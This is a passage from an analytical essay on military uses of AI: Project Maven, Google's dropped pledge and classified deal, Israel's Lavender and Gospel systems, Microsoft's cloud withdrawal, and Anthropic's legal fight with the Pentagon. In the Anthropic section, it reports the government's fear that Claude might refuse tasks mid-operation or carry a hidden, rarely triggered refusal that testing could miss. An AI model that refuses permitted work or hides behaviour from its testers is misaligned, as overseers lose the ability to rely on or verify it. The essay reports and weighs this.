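The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from Probasco. Using the system, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American military history.

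The comparison is striking, but it was not a controlled test. Probasco's team carried out interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The 20 soldiers were working against practice targets in exercises, while the 2,000 were fighting a war. Communications and sensors also improved in the twenty years between the two. The comparison covers speed and staffing, but has no published error rate. It supports the view that Maven saves a lot of labour, though I would not put much weight on the hundredfold ratio.

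There is less evidence on accuracy, and it is less favorable. In one reported test, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps' human analysts, and it did worse outside the desert scenes that dominated its training data. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Others switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. Such monitoring is a safeguard, but it works only when users have time to notice that accuracy has dropped.

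Army leaders want to make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If a 20-person cell made them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Stanley said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran war, or about 340 a day. The Pentagon offers such numbers as proof of success, but they don't measure how many targets were correctly identified. Shanahan, now retired, has questioned whether rapid deployment is undermining rigorous testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

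### The end of the pledge

Google's list of excluded uses lasted six years and eight months, until the company removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. It instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, gave the reasons in a blog post. They cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the dropped promises, a spokesperson pointed to this post, which did not mention the promises. Senator Edward Markey complained in a letter to Google that the new language was vague.

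The argument about democracies is serious, because if AI matters to defence, a company that refuses to help elected governments may be helping their rivals. But it only supports selling to democratic armies, and does little to explain why Google also dropped its promise not to build technology for surveillance that violates international norms.

OpenAI had made a similar change a year earlier. In January 2024 it removed a ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policies but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said that some national security uses fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was working on with DARPA. OpenAI's old rule was broader than Google's 2018 pledge, since on its face it covered even military administrative work, and the revision brought it close to that pledge. Google's own revision went further because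 it removed the exclusion of weapons. By early 2026 OpenAI, too, had a contract for classified work.

### The classified contract and the second protest

Google followed with its own classified agreement in April 2026. It allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", according to *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, a Reuters report in Business Standard that drew on The Information. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Without a veto, the clause on surveillance and weapons is closer to a statement of intent than to a usage limit. Google said that providing its commercial models on standard terms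 was a responsible way to support national security.

Staff had been objecting for some time. In August 2025 Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wrote to colleagues about Project Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a team meeting. A senior manager refused, Breese reports, and Liguori says the company deleted internal posts containing the word "genocide". On 27 April 2026, hours before Google signed, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses on secret networks could occur "without our knowledge", Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* reports.

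Several people then left. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, resigned in June and later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, and Liguori followed in October, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts and that employees have safe ways to raise concerns. In November it told its British staff that it would not enforce a clause forbidding former employees to criticise the company. This makes future protest easier, but the contract remains in force.

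The 2018 protest was in a stronger position than the one in 2026. It had about six times as many signatories, in a company roughly half the size, and the Maven contract was coming up for renewal. By 2026 Google had a large military customer to lose, and the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks. Secrecy also makes it harder for staff to protest. Employees could object to Maven in 2018 because they found out about it, but few at Google will learn what the Pentagon does with a model on a classified network.

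The objection about democratic legitimacy applies to staff as much as to executives, but these employees were only asking Google not to sell.

### What the protest changed

There is strong evidence that Google's withdrawal changed who built Maven, but only weak evidence that it kept the Pentagon from getting what it wanted. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards, and dozens of other companies were willing to help. Probasco found that some worked at a loss or before they had a signed contract. Google later returned to military work on looser terms than those its staff had rejected.

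Some people credit the protest with delaying Maven. This is plausible, because new contractors need time to learn the work, but there is no good public estimate of how long any delay lasted. One documented delay had a different cause, according to an official who in October 2022 blamed Congress for stalling the transfer of Maven to new offices (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

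The protest revealed Google's role in Maven and made the little-known project famous, although its existence had been public since 2017. The openness did not last, and according to DefenseScoop, the three offices that shared responsibility for Maven after 2022 have mostly said little about it. When DefenseScoop's reporters asked in 2026 how the move to a program of record would affect operations, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security, and Palantir referred them to the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

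It is harder to say whether the protest prompted the Pentagon to write its ethical principles for AI, which it adopted in February 2020. The timing fits, and officials who wanted Silicon Valley's help had a reason to reassure its engineers. But the Pentagon had issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 without a staff protest, so it might have written the AI principles anyway.

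## Israel's military AI and Microsoft's withdrawal of services

Google's staff could object to Maven because the Pentagon had hired their company to help build it. Israel's army develops much of its targeting software itself, so the people who know how it works are mostly intelligence soldiers who must keep it secret. Unit 8200, a leading developer, intercepts calls and messages and is roughly Israel's equivalent of the American NSA. Outsiders know about its AI mainly from officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, a few indiscreet lectures, and the army's replies.

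Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit from 2021 to 2024, published a book about such software under a pen name. He argued that an army at war needs more targets than its analysts can find, and that a "target machine" could search the data for targets while people still decided whether to attack. *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, describes a system that closely resembles the one in the book.

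### What the Gospel and Lavender do

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites as targets, while Lavender marks people. Both are decision-support systems, so a person has to approve a strike.

The army first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on people's movements among the system's inputs. Its output reportedly includes an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. Early in the war in Gaza, which followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, the army said publicly that it used AI to "produce reliable targets quickly and accurately", The Times of Israel reported. The army also said that its targets centre had found some 1,200 new targets during the ground offensive.

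Lavender is more contentious. According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, the army used it like this against alleged junior militants:

1. Developers gave the software data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The software learned which features those people shared. Sariel's book gives examples for a machine of this type, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.
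3. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant.
4. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target.
5. An officer checked that the person was a man, usually by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.
6. Tracking software, including a program with the name "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when the man came home.
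7. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a preset limit, and the air force bombed the house.

People choose the threshold, and much depends on where they set it. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that superiors shouted for more targets and that on days with too few, officers attacked people with lower ratings. The software then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

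### The officers' figures

The magazine interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. The army disputes most of what they said.

| Figure | Who gave it | The army's position |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 37,000 people marked | Four of the six officers | No such kill list exists |
| About 10% of them marked in error | Officers, citing an internal check | The tools reduce errors; it gives no rate |
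| About 20 seconds to review a name | B. | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers, who gave different limits | Commanders assess each strike individually |

The error rate reportedly comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually reviewed several hundred names that Lavender had marked and found that 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind them. If the staff chose the names at random, the estimate should be accurate to within three or four percentage points. A 10 percent error rate across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

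The true number could well be higher. Hamas ran a civil government as well as an armed wing, and a source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the developers included civil defence workers in the training data as "Hamas operatives". A lower threshold would probably also let in more mistakes than the staff found in their sample. The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list, and a strike on a correctly identified militant at home could still kill the whole family.

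At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. This check would catch the software's mistake if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked the wrong man. B. said the most common error arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

It is unclear how far other reporting confirms these figures. The Guardian published them too, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 Magazine had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, so both reports relied on the same sources. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) recounts more independent evidence: an intelligence officer told the Associated Press that Lavender scored people from 0 to 100. That supports the description of the scoring but not the 37,000 or the 20 seconds. A separate Washington Post investigation found that senior officers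 had argued about the quality of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post. +972 Magazine also cites UN figures showing that 6,120 of those killed in the first month belonged to just 1,340 families. This is consistent with a policy of bombing homes, but it can't show which homes the software helped choose.

The officers also disagree on timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, it was ending at about the time the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another officer said the loose limits on civilian deaths lasted for most of their service. The software may therefore have had its greatest influence for anything from days to months.

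### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) gives its fullest account of its military AI in an article it last updated on 19 October 2026. It says that an intelligence analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. According to the IDF, the Gospel only suggests where an analyst should look. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says analysts are not allowed to rely on it alone.

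Some of the army's account is compatible with what the officers said. The army describes its rules, while the officers describe what people did under pressure, and a 20-second check is still a check by a person before the bombing. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis, notes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether the army dropped the requirement to examine the evidence, and on whether it set a fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths for a whole class of targets.

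In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", said that the army had a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants and had used it in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. The colonel also stressed that people made the final decisions. +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture. The army contradicted the colonel's description of the system in April 2024, when it told the Guardian that it did not use any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

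Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and rough approximations. But RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the army gives access to its systems. If those systems log when an officer opened a file and when the officer approved the target, the army could fairly easily settle the argument over whether officers spent only 20 seconds on each target.

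### A language model trained on intercepted conversations

Unit 8200 has also built a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, from Palestinians' private conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the model's existence for +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (2025), a joint investigation with the Guardian. One source said the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who introduced himself as the project's leader, told a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv that the aim was to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever had.

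The unit first planned to use a commercial model, but OpenAI refused it direct access and would not let it install the model on the unit's closed network. Commercial models also handled spoken Arabic dialects badly. The army later used OpenAI's technology by buying it through Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, according to the magazine. After October 2023, experts from technology companies joined the unit as reservists and brought the skills it lacked. A supplier's refusal does little to restrict a military that can buy the same product through another company and call up engineers from the industry.

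The model was still in training in late 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the army had started using it. Smaller models were already transcribing and translating calls and picking out people who sounded angry about the occupation, so commanders in the West Bank could search intercepted conversations without knowing Arabic. Intelligence sources told the magazine they were less concerned about accuracy than about how easy the tools made it to find grounds for arresting almost anyone in the West Bank, where the army can detain people without charge for six months at a time. The army declined to answer specific questions and said it used such tools through a rigorous process.

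### The phone archive on Microsoft's cloud

Intercepted calls take up a lot of storage. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* (2025) reports that Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle in late 2021 and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Unit 8200 had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. From 2022 it could store and play back the calls of millions of people.

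The joint investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had stronger evidence than the reporting on Lavender, with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence as well as leaked Microsoft files. The files showed that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, were stored in the Netherlands in July 2025, though some of the data may have belonged to units other than Unit 8200. Three sources from Unit 8200 said that the archive had helped officers prepare airstrikes. Several sources also said in +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* that the archive had prevented attacks on Israelis.

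Microsoft replied that it had not known about the surveillance of civilians and that Nadella had attended only the last ten minutes of the meeting. The army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft had acknowledged in May that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services.

### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft made that acknowledgement when it released the results of its first review, which it had ordered after press reports in January 2025 and protests by its staff. The company and an unnamed outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft (2025) reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It also admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or in the Israeli government's cloud,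 which other companies run.

The Guardian's report on the phone archive appeared on 6 August 2025, and nine days later Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions. It did not name the unit publicly, but *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports, citing sources, that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms.

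In the second review, Microsoft and Covington examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the stored data. Such records can show that a customer is renting a huge amount of storage, but not what is in it. Smith attributed this limit to Microsoft's privacy commitments, and thanked the Guardian for information from outside sources that Microsoft could not obtain itself. The commitments are reasonable, since hospitals, banks and governments would hardly trust a cloud company that read their files in response to press allegations. But under such commitments, a supplier can forbid mass surveillance in its terms and have no routine way to detect it.

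Privacy doesn't fully explain why the first review found nothing. According to the Guardian, company files suggested that Microsoft engineers understood the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some staff in Israel, including veterans of Unit 8200, appear to have known what the project was for. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the second inquiry examined whether employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and the army. So some employees probably already knew part of what headquarters needed to know.

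Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. Its five-page *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* does not change the factual findings from September. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of changes in customers' circumstances, and a way for staff to report concerns anonymously. It will also review how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This last measure may matter most, because a cleared employee can know things about a customer that the law forbids them to tell their managers.

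The summary doesn't mention that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, had left in May along with several other managers. EFF and four other organisations had asked Microsoft that month to publish its findings. EFF complained that outsiders should not have to infer a link between Haimovich's departure and the inquiry.

### Where the data went

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive, by then as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and weeks before Microsoft disabled any services. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, but there is no public confirmation that it arrived there. EFF reports that it asked Amazon for transparency and that the company did not acknowledge the request.

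According to AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, an Israeli security official said the withdrawal did not damage the army's operational capabilities. The official had an obvious reason to play down the effect, but the early transfer makes the claim believable. The army has hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft declined to tell the AP how it would stop the army from moving the work to them.

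The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that the ministry wants to renew its remaining contract with Microsoft on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. Military computing units have already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. The reported terms of those two companies' Nimbus contract would make it harder for them to withdraw services as Microsoft did.

### Leaks and official inquiry

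Press reports on the archive led Microsoft to act within two months, while those on Lavender produced mostly denials. Microsoft's customer had arguably broken its terms of service, its employees had protested in public, and 60 investors had demanded a review of its oversight. The army had written Lavender itself, so no outside company had comparable leverage over its use. Some officers said the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets partly because of American pressure, but that change came before the Lavender investigation was published.

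This kind of journalism depends on insiders willing to take risks. The archive ran for about three years before anyone exposed it, and Lavender reportedly influenced bombing for weeks or months before the public knew about it. Reporters also can't compel anyone to produce records or testify under oath, as a court could.

Official scrutiny has been limited. In April 2024 UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council, condemned the reported use of both targeting systems, according to the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). They cannot compel an army to release its records. No court, parliament or regulator appears to have published findings on Lavender, the Gospel or the phone archive.

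In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that courts there might order cloud providers to restrict services to Israel. Unit 8200 went ahead despite the warning. Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* reports that the army's targeting branch has since grown, and that its number of possible targets has risen by hundreds of percent since the war with Iran in June 2025.

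## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage limits

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off services that a foreign military unit had used in breach of Microsoft's terms. Five months later Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to loosen its terms for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued, and two courts applied similar statutes to largely the same facts but reached opposite results. The lawsuits also revealed emails, contract terms and technical details that usually stay secret.

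### Claude's military uses

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The National Law Review reports that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks.

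Much less is public about what Claude did in particular operations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an April 2026 order in which three appeals judges wrote that the Pentagon had used Claude in connection with "various military operations". The best-known is the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Anthropic gave the court press reports that identified this as the disputed operation, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Claude also answers questions about the data in Maven, and US forces reportedly used it in the first strikes on Iran. Fox News reported that the military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in that war and said that people made the final decisions. None of this shows how much any operation depended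 on Claude, or whether it did more than summarise reports.

Anthropic limits what customers do with Claude by training the model to refuse some tasks, running software that monitors for harmful use, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software can't block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The military usage policy was looser than the civilian one, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. Lin found that these two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

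### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot website. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

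Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

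Two incidents made Michael distrust the company. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably saw this as flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The second incident came during a military operation, when an Anthropic executive talking with a software vendor questioned Claude's use. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive had been worried about law, ethics or Claude's competence.

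On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

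### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barring anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have forced a cloud company that sold computing to both the military and Anthropic to give up one of them as a customer.

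Michael set out the formal reasons afterwards in a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. Anthropic received them on 4 March, the same day that Michael told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, or by the start of September. The order also applied to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

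Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. On 9 March it filed two lawsuits, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to a particular court.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 out of concern that a global computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attacks through its suppliers. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 law that covers federal agencies generally. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may review decisions under § 4713 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The two statutes' definitions differ in a few words.

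| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage the product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what result | Someone can surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" the system | Someone can surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
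| Ruling | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September 2026 |

Under both statutes the secretary must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin had suspended the measures on 26 March while the case continued, and in August ruled that Anthropic's conduct did not fit the definition in § 3252. An adversary who may "sabotage" or "subvert" a system acts covertly, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in contract talks. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

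The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and he repeated this in a sworn statement on 17 March. A second statement a week later omitted the warning. By then, Anthropic had explained that a deployed Claude model doesn't change and that the company can't access it. To alter the model, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before installing it.

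The remaining fear was that Anthropic might build a hidden refusal into a future model. This fear has some basis, because testers can only sample a model's behaviour and could miss a refusal that appears in rare circumstances. But it applies to any supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular. Anthropic's strong views on how the military should use its product were some reason for suspicion, but it had also announced its limits in advance, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do.

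Procedural failures also weakened the Pentagon's case. Its own regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael provided it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the discussion of less intrusive measures that the statute requires. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

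Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth's post attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Lin ruled that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to reply before acting. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president's order had exceeded the powers of the office. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from someone else.

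Commentators on the right disagreed about the ruling. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, welcomed it as a check on flimsy allegations against businesses. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute agreed with Lin that national security can't end judicial review, but argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

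### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. On 25 September the same three judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

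Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started from what Anthropic admitted. The company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and on more than one occasion those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Katsas then reasoned as follows:

1. To train a model to refuse tasks is to "manipulate" its design and operation. The majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition.
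2. The definition covers "any person" and does not require a bad motive. Katsas wrote that it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and accepted that the company had "noble intentions".
3. Anthropic could train its contractual limits into future versions of Claude. It had also disputed whether those limits covered a live operation, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical system would "fail to engage" when needed.
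4. Less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, because the Pentagon would have had to review Claude's uses system by system, with delay, expense and uncertainty. Hegseth could choose a clean break.

The evidence for past refusals is weaker than the majority's summary suggests. In California, the government repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but staff there were using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The third step is stronger. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

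Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy for AI safety, and excluded the company only when it refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Both courts noted that officials kept negotiating during the public argument. The majority took this as a sign that the Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's speech, while Lin thought it showed that officials did not really fear sabotage. The inferences are compatible, since officials might have been annoyed by the publicity and still have wanted the contract. But Lin was also judging the president's order and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which went far beyond any contract dispute and are harder to explain without a wish to punish.

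The two rulings don't formally conflict on the statutes. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked the hostile motive § 3252 requires, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. In dissent, Henderson interpreted "or otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it. Judges often assume that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to the specific items. This list includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so Henderson would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive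 acts.

Henderson's reading has a good textual argument. If any deliberate change to a product is manipulation, then so is adding an unwanted function, with or without malice, and Congress had no need to include the word "maliciously". The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have copied "an adversary" from the earlier statute, and that a hidden fault is just as dangerous if its maker meant well.

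The two sides also disagreed about the consequences. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Henderson's warning that a contractor would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In the National Law Review's examples from ordinary business, a firm that can suspend an online service when a customer doesn't pay could "deny" the government access, and any developer that sends out software updates could "manipulate" a product. On the majority's reading, the main protection for such firms is that the secretary must find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable. The court readily accepted those findings in this case.

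### The rehearing petition and the ban in practice

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's notice and reply requirements, that the ruling conflicted with the court's due process precedents, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who urged the court to take the case, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports.

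The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, given how many suppliers the new definition could cover. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split on the panel makes the prediction reasonable.

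Until the full court acts, the § 4713 designation and Lin's permanent injunction against the other measures both remain in force. The Pentagon may remove Claude and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still buy it, and contractors may use it for other customers.

In practice the ban may reach further. Contractors must not use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract", and lawyers aren't sure whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Many contractors have been asked to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. The National Law Review predicts that some will drop Anthropic altogether because that is simpler than tracing every use. If they do, the remaining ban could produce part of the boycott that Lin struck down.

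The government's behaviour has been less consistent. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials that month. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

### Who should set the limits

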